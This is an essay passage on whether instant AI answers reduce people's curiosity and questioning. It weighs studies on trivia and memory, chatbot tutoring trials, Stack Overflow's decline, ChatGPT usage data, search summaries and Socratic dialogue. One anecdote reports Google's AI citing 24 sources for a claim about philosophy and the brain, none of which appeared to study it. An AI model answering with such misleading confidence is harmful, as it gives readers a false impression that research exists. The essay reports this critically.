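Cohen, a historian, took the history section of an exam used to grade AI models and failed it, while the best models did better. He concluded that the exam doesn't measure what scholars value most in advanced research, the ability to come up with unusual and often open-ended questions.

His example is the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot's 1967 paper "How Long Is the Coast of Britain?" The answer depends on the length of the ruler, though the question looks like one for a search engine. A coastline has bays within bays, so a shorter ruler follows more of them and gives a greater length. In Mandelbrot's formula, the measured length is proportional to *r*^(1 − *D*), where *r* is the length of the ruler and *D* is a number that reflects how jagged the coast is. For a straight line *D* is 1, and the ruler makes no difference. For the west coast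 of Britain *D* is about 1.25, so a ruler one-sixteenth as long gives twice the length. The study of such shapes grew into fractal geometry.

Cohen believes that a language model trained on everything written before 1966 would not have been curious about the coast of Britain. Nobody has run that experiment, and he wrote before most of the year's mathematical results. But his example illustrates the concern even without a claim about what AI can't do. Someone who asks a chatbot for the length of the coast may get a figure in kilometers within seconds and never notice that it depends on the length of the ruler, though a good reply would mention this. Mandelbrot's question was valuable because he kept pursuing it after an answer was available, and people are less likely to do that when they get an answer quickly and it is stated with confidence.

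Cohen classes AI's results as what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", which solves puzzles within an accepted framework, as opposed to the rare shifts that replace the framework. Kuhn held that new questions come from anomalies, observations that don't fit the framework, and Cohen suggests building tools that show scholars unexpected material or point out what nobody has studied. If such tools would help as he expects, AI could increase the supply of good questions.

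The philosopher Philipp Koralus used Kuhn to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In the keynote lecture at the University of Oxford's *Vice-Chancellor's Colloquium on AI*, he called AI a paradigm shift that is "dramatically changing the question landscape". His examples were questions about AI itself. Researchers once expected to work out a theory of logic, probability or the brain before they could build intelligent machines. Instead, engineers built the machines first, and people now have to ask in what sense the machines are intelligent and what to build with them.

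The two positions are compatible because Cohen is talking about AI as a tool that answers existing questions, and Koralus is talking about AI as something new that people have questions about. Neither said that machines are using up the questions. If anything, Koralus's lecture is evidence that AI has given philosophers more to ask.

### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

People could keep asking plenty of questions but about fewer things. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised this worry in an early and influential paper, *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in Nature in 2024. They described an illusion of "exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are considering every testable hypothesis but are considering only those that suit AI tools. They compared the result to a field planted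 with a single crop, which yields more but is more vulnerable. They argued that this narrowing was a risk but did not measure whether it had happened.

Qianyue Hao and colleagues measured AI's effect on research in a study of 41.3 million natural science papers, published in Nature in 2026. They trained a language model to recognize papers whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists collectively studied shrank by 4.63%, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22%. In a passage Cohen quotes, the researchers say that work using AI moves "towards areas richest in data" and seems to automate established fields more than it explores new ones.

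The study is observational, so some of the difference may come from the kind of scientist who takes up AI. The contraction is also modest, at less than 5%. More importantly, scientists who use AI crowd into topics with a lot of data because the tools need data, and they would do so even if the tools were slow. Most of the papers also predate chatbots. The study therefore supports the worry that AI leads scientists to ask about fewer things, but it gives little reason to blame the speed of the answers.

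### How far the speed premise holds in research

In mathematics, AI now answers some questions much faster than people could, and faster than people can understand the answers. It doesn't answer questions faster than people can ask them, because people had already asked them and most are still open. The one exception is famous problems, which AI is resolving faster than new ones can replace them. A problem takes years to become famous, and AI resolved about a third of the top 100 in six months.

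If AI keeps solving mathematical problems at its current pace, mathematicians will have to find new problems to care about sooner than they expected. This may be harder than it was for their predecessors, because they will often have to start from proofs that few people have understood. The premise that AI answers questions faster than people can ask them is even weaker outside mathematics. Much of the speed depends on having a precise question and a program that can check the answer, and questions about the purpose of a life have neither.

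## What people lose when the answer comes at once

The claim that fast answers lead people to ask fewer or worse questions rests partly on the idea that the time before an answer arrives is useful. Anne-Laure Le Cunff argued for the value of this time in a July 2026 New York Times essay, which The Straits Times also published as *Why AI summaries pose a danger to learning* (2026). She worked at Google about a decade ago, when the company often judged web content by how much people clicked and scrolled. More than 60% of Google searches in the United States now end without a click, because people read the AI summary and leave.

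Le Cunff holds that curiosity needs a gap between wanting to know something and finding it out. She writes that this gap is "where most of the learning actually happens". During that time, people also learn from whatever else they come across, such as an article next to the one they wanted. A tool that answers in three seconds closes the gap before this can happen. No single loss is serious, but she expects the losses to add up until people are better at extracting ready-made conclusions than at making their own connections.

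She fears that "questions will become endpoints", so that an answer no longer leads to the next question, though she does not expect people to stop asking.

Her essay treats searching and waiting as if they were the same. Someone searching through ten links may come across something unexpected, unlike someone watching a progress bar for ten minutes. Her best example involves neither searching nor waiting. In 1964 the physicists Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson heard a persistent hiss in their radio antenna, which turned out to be radiation left over from the Big Bang. They made the discovery because they didn't settle for the quick answer that the equipment was noisy.

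### Trivia questions and strangers' faces

Le Cunff doesn't name the experiment behind her claim about the brain, but her description fits the one in *States of curiosity modulate hippocampus-dependent learning via the dopaminergic circuit* (Gruber, Gelman and Ranganath, 2014). Nineteen people rated trivia questions by how much they wanted to know the answers. From the questions each person couldn't answer, the researchers picked 56 that made the person curious and 56 that didn't.

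Each person then lay in a brain scanner and saw the questions one at a time, waiting 14 seconds after each question for the answer. In the middle of the wait, a stranger's face appeared, and the person judged whether someone like that would know the answer. About 20 minutes after the scan, the researchers gave a surprise memory test on the faces, followed by one on the answers.

People recalled 70.6% of the answers they had been curious about and 54.1% of the others. For the faces, the scores after a correction for guessing were 42.4% and 38.2%, a difference of about two faces in 50. The effect size, which is the average difference divided by how much it varied from person to person, was about 1.3 for the answers and 0.45 for the faces.

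Le Cunff writes that curious people remember unrelated information "far better", but Gruber and colleagues call the effect on faces small. Their one-tailed test, which checks for a difference only in the predicted direction, gave a *p*-value of 0.032. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.06. When they repeated the experiment and tested memory a day later, the advantage held for faces that people recognized with confidence (35.2% against 31.2%) but was not significant for faces overall.

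There is much stronger evidence that curiosity helps people remember the answers themselves. In *Hippocampal convergence during anticipatory midbrain activation promotes subsequent memory formation*, another brain-scanning study with trivia questions, 23 people recalled 63% of the answers they were more curious about and 40% of the rest.

The scans showed more activity in two parts of the brain's reward system when a question made someone curious. The hippocampus, which is important for forming memories, was no more active for those questions on average. But people whose memory for faces benefited most from curiosity also tended to show more of the hippocampal activity linked to remembering.

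Everybody waited 14 seconds for every answer, and only their level of curiosity varied, so the results don't show whether a longer wait is better than a shorter one. They suggest that curiosity helps, and people can be curious while asking a chatbot.

### How long the benefit lasts

Two of the same researchers later helped test whether it mattered how soon the face appeared. In *Temporal proximity to the elicitation of curiosity is key for enhancing memory*, Murphy, Dehmelt and colleagues (2021) showed 61 people the face either one second or seven seconds after the question disappeared. At one second, curiosity improved memory for the face by 3.9 percentage points. At seven seconds, it made no significant difference. In a second experiment, with 32 people, the advantage from curiosity was 15.8 points for faces shown after two seconds, 5.5 after four, 1.3 after six and −0.6 after eight.

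On these figures, the extra learning Le Cunff describes fades within seconds, even though the question is unanswered. Her three-second AI answer would cut short this period of extra learning, but making people wait ten minutes would not extend it. Murphy and colleagues conclude that learning benefits from the moment when curiosity arises, not from "sustained anticipation".

The data are still partly compatible with Le Cunff's argument. In the second experiment, when people were curious, their memory for faces stayed about level throughout the wait. Curiosity's advantage shrank because memory for faces improved late in the wait when the questions were dull, from 24% to 37%. Waiting for any answer may therefore help a little, perhaps because people are unsure what is coming. To test this, researchers would need to compare these trials with trials that had no wait.

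We can learn little from an experiment like this about habits that form over years. Each participant saw both kinds of question in the scanner within an hour or so, too short a time to make anyone a more or less curious person. Neither team tested the claim that small losses add up. To do that, researchers would have to give some people fast answers and others slow ones for months, and see which group explored more.

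### A chatbot that withholds the answer

Experiments with chatbots come closer to the question. Most study cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as using a shopping list instead of memorizing the items. Offloading usually improves performance while the aid is there, so these experiments test people again after taking it away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025, describes a trial at a Turkish high school. The trial took place in the fall of 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In four 90-minute sessions, the students practiced mathematics that made up about 15% of the semester's curriculum. One group had only textbooks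 and notes. Another had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third had GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints without giving away the answer.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that during practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the test afterwards, when nobody had a chatbot, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the textbook group. Bastani and colleagues think students had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

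Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, so there is little reason to think that one replied much faster than the other. They differed in the content of their replies. GPT Tutor replied at once but left the student to work out the answer, so there was still an interval between question and answer, and the student spent it working. This supports Le Cunff's view that the interval is valuable better than the trivia experiment does. It also suggests that designers could preserve the interval without slowing the chatbot down. But the students with GPT Tutor learned no more than those with a textbook, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems.

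Most other trials also suggest that it matters whether a chatbot gives away the answer. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners toward different ways of using the same AI. In four of them, learners steered toward doing the work themselves did better on later tests. In one of the other two, written guidance led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

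### Giving up sooner

If fast answers make people less willing to stay with a hard question, that would explain a decline in asking better than a lower test score would. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this willingness by giving people a "skip" button. Their three randomized experiments had a total of 1,222 participants, recruited online.

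In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with the solutions, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar was then removed without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

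Some of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who couldn't do fractions could pass by copying from the AI. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so the control group lost far more of its weakest members. To correct for this, Liu and colleagues ran a second, larger experiment that screened people with a test beforehand. The AI group still gave fewer correct answers (71% against 77%), a smaller but statistically significant gap. It also skipped more problems (10% against 7%), but that difference was not significant.

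In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had received AI help answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%. Persistence was significantly lower after AI help in two of the three experiments, but not in the best-controlled test on fractions.

In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the main result. Those who had AI available but didn't use it did best, at 89%, presumably because they were already better at fractions.

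Liu and colleagues suggest that a few minutes with AI change how long people think a task should take, which makes unaided work feel harder. If so, speed itself causes the damage, as the argument about fast answers requires. A simpler explanation is that people dislike losing a tool that was doing their work, especially when they earn the same however many problems they solve. The researchers tested people immediately after removing the AI and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, so it may be a passing mood rather than a habit.

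### The essay-writing study

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), a widely discussed study of AI and thinking, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab used electroencephalography (EEG) to record people's brain activity as they wrote short essays. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) describe the design in a comment on the paper. Fifty-four people wrote essays in three sessions over several months, 18 using ChatGPT, 18 using a search engine and 18 using neither. Eighteen of them returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT.

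The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain areas, felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. Some of these effects lingered when the group wrote without help. *PAUSE* (2026) recounts that Kosmyna's team coined the term "cognitive debt" for this.

Stanković and colleagues praise the study for its ambition and dataset but doubt much of the analysis. They calculate that a study of this design would need about 159 people to be reliable. Some comparisons rested on two to four essays per group. Kosmyna's team ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data without making clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. The results and discussion sections are inconsistent about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session. The brain data are also more mixed than the headline finding, since the ChatGPT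 group showed stronger connections than the search-engine group in some frequency bands.

The poor quoting is the easiest finding to believe, but it may only mean that people don't memorize sentences they didn't write. The search-engine group also used an outside aid, yet it quoted as well as the group without one. This is evidence against the idea that all offloading does harm, and it fits Le Cunff's preference for searching over receiving a summary. But 18 people per group are too few to settle either point.

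### Where the saved time goes

Some trials have found that AI helps people learn. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, that group averaged 7.2 percentage points above the control group's 56.3%.

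A week later they were still ahead, by 3.9 points on a control average of 50.0%. The *p*-value was 0.068, just above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. Students with AI access also broke the rules more often on the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the early gain roughly in half. Nobody broke the rules in the second session.

Most students used the full 35 minutes, and the average time was about the same with or without AI. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and looking for information. So here fast answers gave students more time for the kind of exploring that Le Cunff thinks people will lose.

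But students in the laboratory had no reason to hurry, because they had to stay for at least 50 minutes. In ordinary life they can stop when they have an answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering 3.2 million interactions over ten years according to *PAUSE*. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so the study infers its role from which kinds of problems showed the changes and whether students were supervised.

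Contractor and Reyes also describe a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI users did worse on exams. Nearly all of the drop was among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students scored just as well. Speed itself may not be the cause, because students who copy answers finish early. But the result is hard to reconcile with the view that AI harms learning however people use it.

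The harm can occur even when AI saves no time. Osmani reports in *Don't Outsource the Learning* that software engineers in an Anthropic trial in early 2026 learned a new programming library with or without AI. Both groups finished equally fast, but those with AI scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others scored 67%.

Some trials find no change in what people can do alone. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), an AI tutor raised students' homework scores in a course on mathematical proof but neither helped nor harmed their exam results. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equal gains on questions from the GRE, an exam for graduate school applicants. However, it tested people immediately afterward. It also had no group that practiced alone, so the tutors may have added nothing to the practice.

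Contractor and Reyes combined 14 experiments and found a modest average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in test scores for people who had used AI. The average includes the Turkish results. Anyone who claims that quick answers generally make people learn less has to explain this gain. It is still consistent with a narrower claim, that people learn less when they let AI do the part of the work that would have taught them something.

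### The food machine

Even if waiting for an answer helps people learn, someone might still prefer to have the answer at once. When the philosophy blog Daily Nous discussed Le Cunff's essay, a commenter called Barnaby 2 imagined a machine that gives you food whenever you are hungry. It would eliminate the time people spend wanting food, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He argued that, other things being equal, it is better to get what you want quickly, because you can then pursue other things.

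Another commenter, Pauline Rodgers, replied that on this principle people should eat dinner very fast, and anyone who wants to live their life should want to reach the end of it as soon as possible. Her examples don't refute the principle. A hungry person can want dinner served immediately and then want an hour to enjoy it. Someone who wants to live doesn't want to have finished living, so the principle doesn't imply that they should hurry to the end.

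Her examples do show that the principle applies only to things that are good to have. Some good things are activities, which take time. A person doing a crossword could turn to the solutions page and see every word immediately, but most don't, because they want to solve the puzzle themselves.

Whether Barnaby 2 is right about curiosity depends on what the curious person wants. *The Curiosity Paradox* (Mishra, 2026) uses the psychologist Jordan Litman's distinction between deprivation curiosity, the urge to close a gap in one's knowledge, and discovery curiosity, the pleasure of exploring. Deprivation curiosity is like hunger, because the person wants it to end. Someone waiting for a biopsy result wants to know now, and it would be cruel to praise the benefits of the wait. Hunger is a bad model for discovery curiosity, since people who browse a library enjoy the browsing itself.

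A third commenter, Geoff, pointed out that the machine would be terrible for someone trying to keep to a strict diet. This is the better objection, because it applies even to people who only want the food. The dieter wants to eat now and also wants to be healthy, and the machine satisfies the first wish at the expense of the second. In the same way, a student may want the answer to problem seven and also want to be able to do algebra. The Turkish students with GPT Base got more answers in practice but did worse on the test.

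Barnaby 2 could reply that a student who will always have a chatbot doesn't need to do algebra alone. That is right for some skills, and few people regret losing the ability to extract square roots by hand. Liu and colleagues answer that fractions are a step toward other skills, so a child who never learns them can't follow algebra, even with help.

He could also point to the time the machine saves. Belshaw, in *The "U-shaped curve" of cognitive offloading to AI tools*, summarizes a March 2026 argument by Lodge and Loble that offloading is not harmful in itself, and that its effect depends on how people use the mental effort it frees. The Middlebury students used that effort for reading, while the students on the mathematics platform seem to have used it for something other than mathematics.

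The analogy between hunger and curiosity has another weakness. Hunger returns every few hours, however quickly the last meal arrived, but curiosity about a subject returns only if something, often the last answer, leaves a person wanting to know more. A machine that answered people instantly might therefore leave them with less to wonder about. Le Cunff's worry about endpoints is that this will happen, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

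### From fractions to self-understanding

The researchers scored participants against known answers, which nobody has for questions such as what a person should value or how to live with a loss. Someone can be bad at fractions and still understand their own life clearly, so lower test scores are not evidence that people understand themselves less.

The results on persistence might bear on self-understanding if relying on AI for easy problems makes people give up sooner on anything hard, since they would then presumably give up sooner on hard questions about themselves. But Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the habit spreads from one kind of problem to another. They tested people on fractions after fraction problems and on reading after reading problems, and they caution against assuming that the effect applies to all tasks.

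The loss might not spread from one kind of question to another, because a quick answer settles some questions and leaves others open. The answer to 5/6 − 1/3 is 1/2 whoever works it out, so a person who has been told it has nothing left to settle. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive their father can also get a reply in five seconds, but they still have to decide whether they agree with it, and then whether to call him. The reply may end the matter for someone who wanted permission to stop thinking about it, while someone else may struggle with the question for days afterward.

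Neuroscience doesn't offer much evidence either. The *Daily Nous* post asked how brain studies like those Le Cunff cites would describe philosophical inquiry, which often lengthens the time between a question and its answer. For fun, its writer asked Google's AI, which replied that philosophy engages the brain's reward networks and improves memory, and listed 24 sources. As far as the writer could tell, none of them discussed a study of people doing philosophy. A reader who hadn't checked the sources would have thought scientists had already answered the question.

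## Whether people who use AI ask fewer or worse questions

Critics who say AI makes people ask less tend to conflate four things: how many questions people ask, whom they ask, how good the questions are, and how long people pursue them. These can change in different directions. Imagine a programmer who used to post one careful question a month on a forum and now types twenty hasty ones a day into a chatbot. The programmer asks more questions, but they may be worse, and the programmer may drop them sooner. Counts of forum posts and chatbot messages would give opposite impressions of how the programmer's curiosity had changed.

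### The collapse of Stack Overflow

In an early study, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. They compared it with its Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was then worse at mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell significantly relative to these sites. New posts received about the same votes as before, which suggests that the missing posts weren't just the poor ones.

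Since then, programmers have almost stopped posting questions on Stack Overflow. They posted 1.34 million in 2022 and 109,000 in 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that used Stack Overflow's database. In July 2026 they posted 1,442, compared with 207,204 in the peak month of March 2014.

AI isn't the only cause of the decline in questions on Stack Overflow. The yearly total fell by 39% between 2016 and 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of 2022. The site also had a reputation for hostility. PPC Land cites research that found 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, silence or unexplained negative votes. A chatbot doesn't treat beginners this way, so some people may now ask it questions they would have been too embarrassed to post.

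Programmers have probably moved their questions to ChatGPT rather than stopped asking them, since a programmer whose code doesn't work still needs to find out why. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study by Burtch and colleagues in which ChatGPT reduced questions on Stack Overflow but had no effect on Reddit, a general discussion site. If people had lost interest in talking to each other online, activity on Reddit should have fallen too.

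When a question moves to a private chat, nobody else can learn from the answer, and no stranger can point out that the person is asking the wrong thing. This is a loss of shared inquiry, like the one Litt described on MathOverflow, but the person may be as curious as ever.

### How much people ask ChatGPT

Many questions that people once asked elsewhere may now go to ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, a team that included OpenAI staff, used a program to sort about 1.1 million messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" meant seeking information or advice, "doing" meant wanting the chatbot to produce something, such as an email, and "expressing" covered messages that did neither. In July 2024 asking and doing each made up about 46% of messages. By late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%.

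The total also grew fast, from 451 million messages a day in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. Together, these figures imply that asking messages rose from roughly 210 million a day to 1.4 billion. Much of the growth came from new users, but existing users also sent more messages. In newer data from OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at first.

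In mid-2025 about 5% of ChatGPT messages, or about 130 million a day, sought technical help, which includes programming. Stack Overflow received fewer than 7,000 questions a day at its peak. If only one in a thousand of those ChatGPT messages was a question someone would once have posted on Stack Overflow, ChatGPT was still receiving almost twenty times as many as Stack Overflow did at its peak.

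Some messages aren't questions, though. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for activities to do with teenagers and then types "10 more". Some questions have also moved to ChatGPT from search engines. The share of messages seeking specific information rose from 14% to 24% in a year, and the researchers call this use a very close substitute for web search. To find out whether people ask more questions overall, researchers would have to follow the same people across chatbots, search engines and conversations with friends. Even so, it is hard to conclude from this growth that people are asking fewer questions.

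The latest figures suggest that people may also ask fewer questions because they delegate tasks to AI. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, reports that "doing" now dominates at work, while "asking" is still the largest category elsewhere. Someone who delegates a task also delegates the questions it involves. A person who asks a chatbot what to check before renting an apartment will probably wonder about damp and noise, but someone who tells an AI agent to find an apartment may never think about either. The published data probably understate this shift, because OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent. As with the loan decisions in Eisikovits's example, though, this loss doesn't depend on how fast the AI works.

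### Whether the questions are getting worse

Questions on Stack Overflow appear to have improved. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, about a third were basic and about 15% were advanced. Three years after its release, 7% were basic and 54% were advanced. Basic questions declined mainly on popular topics, for which AI models had plenty of training data.

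Neha Sharma and Simin Li used a rough measure of originality, whether a question combined topics in ways not seen before. Knowledge at Wharton reports that such questions rose by 3.9%, or roughly 1,672 a month, in the months after ChatGPT's launch, while questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%.

Neither result shows that people have started asking better questions. The average question on the site can get harder because people take their easy ones elsewhere, even if the questions they ask overall haven't changed. Most of the hard questions disappeared from the site too, but later than the easy ones. If the shares for Python held across the whole site, programmers posted about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025. By July 2026, the whole site received fewer questions in a month than the early increase in original questions that Sharma and Li found.

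Researchers would need to see people's private questions to judge their quality. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) came close, using the complete ChatGPT histories that 300 regular users donated, about 825,000 exchanges. It found that each person's range of topics widened over time, with more conversations about health and mental health. This counts against the idea that chatbots narrow what people ask about. But the study didn't measure the depth of the questions, and Cooperman worried that she had stopped asking deep ones even though hers were varied.

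### How long people pursue a question

There is better evidence that people leave a search sooner. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 people for a month. When Google showed an AI summary, they clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one.

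Some of this difference could come from the searches themselves, because Google shows summaries more often for certain kinds of query. A randomized experiment with 1,065 people avoids this problem. According to PPC Land, it found that the summaries reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8% without measurably improving how people rated the experience.

A person who doesn't click may have found the answer. In a Microsoft study, *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) judged that 53.2% of searches that ended without a click had succeeded. On Friedman's view of inquiry, those people were right to stop. The worrying searches are the others, nearly half, which ended with neither a click nor a satisfactory answer.

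In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026), 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. But people can pursue a question without leaving the chat. The users who donated their histories averaged six exchanges per conversation, though a few very long conversations raise that average. Six exchanges may well involve more thought than one click. However, they are all with the same source, whereas someone who reads three websites may find that they disagree and have to work out why.

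### Products that get ahead of the question

Google Instant predicted the rest of a query that someone had begun typing, but chatbots can now predict the next question before the user starts typing. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes one such system. "CTR" stands for click-through rate, the share of people who click on a suggestion. A language model writes several follow-up questions based on the user's latest question, the reply, the earlier conversation, and questions that often occurred together in similar conversations. It also uses a profile that may include the user's age and interests.

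Some suggested questions continue the user's line of thought, while others are meant to lead the conversation somewhere new. *From Clicks to Preference* (2025) calls the second kind increasingly central to systems like ChatGPT and Claude. In both cases the machine supplies the question as well as the answer, and the user only has to accept the suggestion.

AI summaries in search work differently, answering follow-up questions before people think of them. Someone who searches for the symptoms of flu may read how long it lasts before wondering about that.

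AI can brief people before they ask anything. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, which does research overnight based on a person's past chats and, if they allow it, their calendar and email. It presents the results as cards in the morning. A card about a football team probably replaces a question for someone who asks about that team every day. But a card about something the person would never have asked about may prompt a new question.

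A small experiment in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) supports the more hopeful possibility. Its 28 participants explored online content with an AI that either spoke first or waited for them to speak. Those whose AI spoke first scored higher for serendipity, the sense of coming across something unexpected and welcome (5.7 against 4.3). Eisikovits feared that recommendation engines would destroy this experience. The two groups felt about equally in control, but with only 14 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

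In the donated histories, ChatGPT ended its reply with a question or suggestion in about 43% of exchanges, and users followed it up about 43% of the time. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period.

Karnam and colleagues defined steering broadly, so their finding is weaker evidence than it seems that AI is taking over the asking. They counted steering as successful when a user accepted an offer to write a meal plan, but also when ChatGPT asked how old a user's child was and the user replied "six". The program that labeled the exchanges was right only 75% of the time. Nobody knows what the users would have asked if ChatGPT had offered nothing. A company that runs a chatbot could easily help answer this with an experiment that switches off the suggestions for some users.

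### Plato's complaint about writing

Defenders of AI often reply that people have made this complaint about every new medium. Their oldest example is Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, in which Socrates tells a story about the Egyptian god Theuth offering the invention of writing to King Thamus. Theuth promises that it will improve people's wisdom and memory. Thamus replies that people who rely on writing will stop exercising their memories, and that they will read a great deal without being taught and so seem wise when they aren't.

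Thamus's complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken memory is an early version of the worry about cognitive offloading, and he may have been partly right. People who can look things up have less reason to memorize long poems, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that skill back. The example shows that a real loss can be worth accepting, not that such complaints are false. Whether the loss from AI is worth accepting depends on what people lose and gain from using it.

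Socrates then adds his own objection, comparing writing to painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent if anyone asks them something. A written text likewise seems to understand what it says, but a reader who wants to learn more gets the same words every time. The text also can't choose its readers or defend itself against criticism.

Much of this isn't true of a chatbot, because a reader can ask it what a sentence means, challenge the reply, or request a version for a ten-year-old. People who cite Socrates to show that the worry about AI is old are citing his complaint that writing can't answer questions. AI largely fixes that fault, and the complaint is almost the opposite of the worry that AI answers too many questions.

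Socrates wanted more from a conversation than replies. He says that a sensible farmer sows seed in suitable soil and waits months for the crop, and forces plants to grow in about a week only for amusement or a festival. Good teaching, he says, plants words whose seeds grow into other words in other minds. So he cared about speed and about whether an answer leads to anything further. In many of Plato's dialogues, he also asks most of the questions. The boy in the *Meno* learned about squares by answering Socrates, whereas a chatbot user usually asks the questions.

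### Assistants that ask back

Designers can reverse these roles, as they partly did with the Turkish mathematics tutor that gave hints. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested Wayfinding AI, a health assistant built at Google that asks users about their situation. When someone wanted to understand a test result, for example, it asked about recent infections, surgeries or injuries. In the main trial, 130 people discussed their own health questions with this assistant and with an ordinary one, in random order. The ordinary assistant asked no questions in 90% of its first replies.

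People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better suited to their circumstances. When they wanted to know the cause of a symptom, they also had longer conversations with it, averaging 5.0 turns against 3.3. They were no more likely to say they would choose it for a future search.

However, users spent many of those turns answering the assistant. With the ordinary assistant, they ended the conversation sooner but more often asked for more detail or moved on to a new topic. When the assistant asked more questions, users spent a smaller share of their turns asking their own. That is reasonable in medicine, because someone with a painful rash mainly wants to know what it is. But it means an assistant can ask excellent questions without making its users more inquisitive.

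An earlier version had scattered its questions through long answers, and most people ignored them. One participant took them as "just questions for me to ask myself and to think about". Sayres and colleagues saw this as a problem and later moved the questions to a separate column. A question to think about alone might be the most useful thing an assistant could offer someone deciding whether to leave a marriage.

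*Reflecti-Mate* (2026) describes an assistant for people making decisions that asks one question at a time, such as what emotions come up when the person thinks about deciding. Its instructions are to stay neutral and not introduce new viewpoints.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, explains why a question from a machine can be as valuable as one's own. His example is a person who believes that knowledge is justified true belief. Someone asks this person to imagine looking at a stopped watch that happens to show the right time. Most people decide this wouldn't be knowledge and so change their view. Koralus argues that the new view is their own because they reached it by their own judgment, no matter who raised the question.

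Koralus doesn't think every question helps. Suppose someone in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables, but a delivery app asks whether they have seen what's most popular today. They may order something else for fear of missing out, a reason they would reject if they thought about it. Koralus's test is whether a question helps people reach "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek word for questioning), in which they would keep their judgments after considering the other relevant questions. A follow-up that a chatbot suggests because many people click on it could easily fail this test for the same reason as the app's question.

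Koralus wants AI to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students face the main questions about a subject but leaves them free to disagree. Users would control their own systems, and their conversations would be private. No trial has tested the proposal, and the hardest part may be deciding which questions are relevant. Koralus thinks communities of inquirers work this out gradually and never settle it completely.

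He also does not object to quick answers as such. Someone who has stocked a fridge with care can decide what to eat by looking inside, because they would make the same choice after considering health or cost. By this standard, a fast answer from a chatbot does no harm if the person would still accept it after thinking about the questions they skipped. But people who always skip those questions have no way of knowing which answers they would still accept.

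## Human self-understanding and why asking might be part of it

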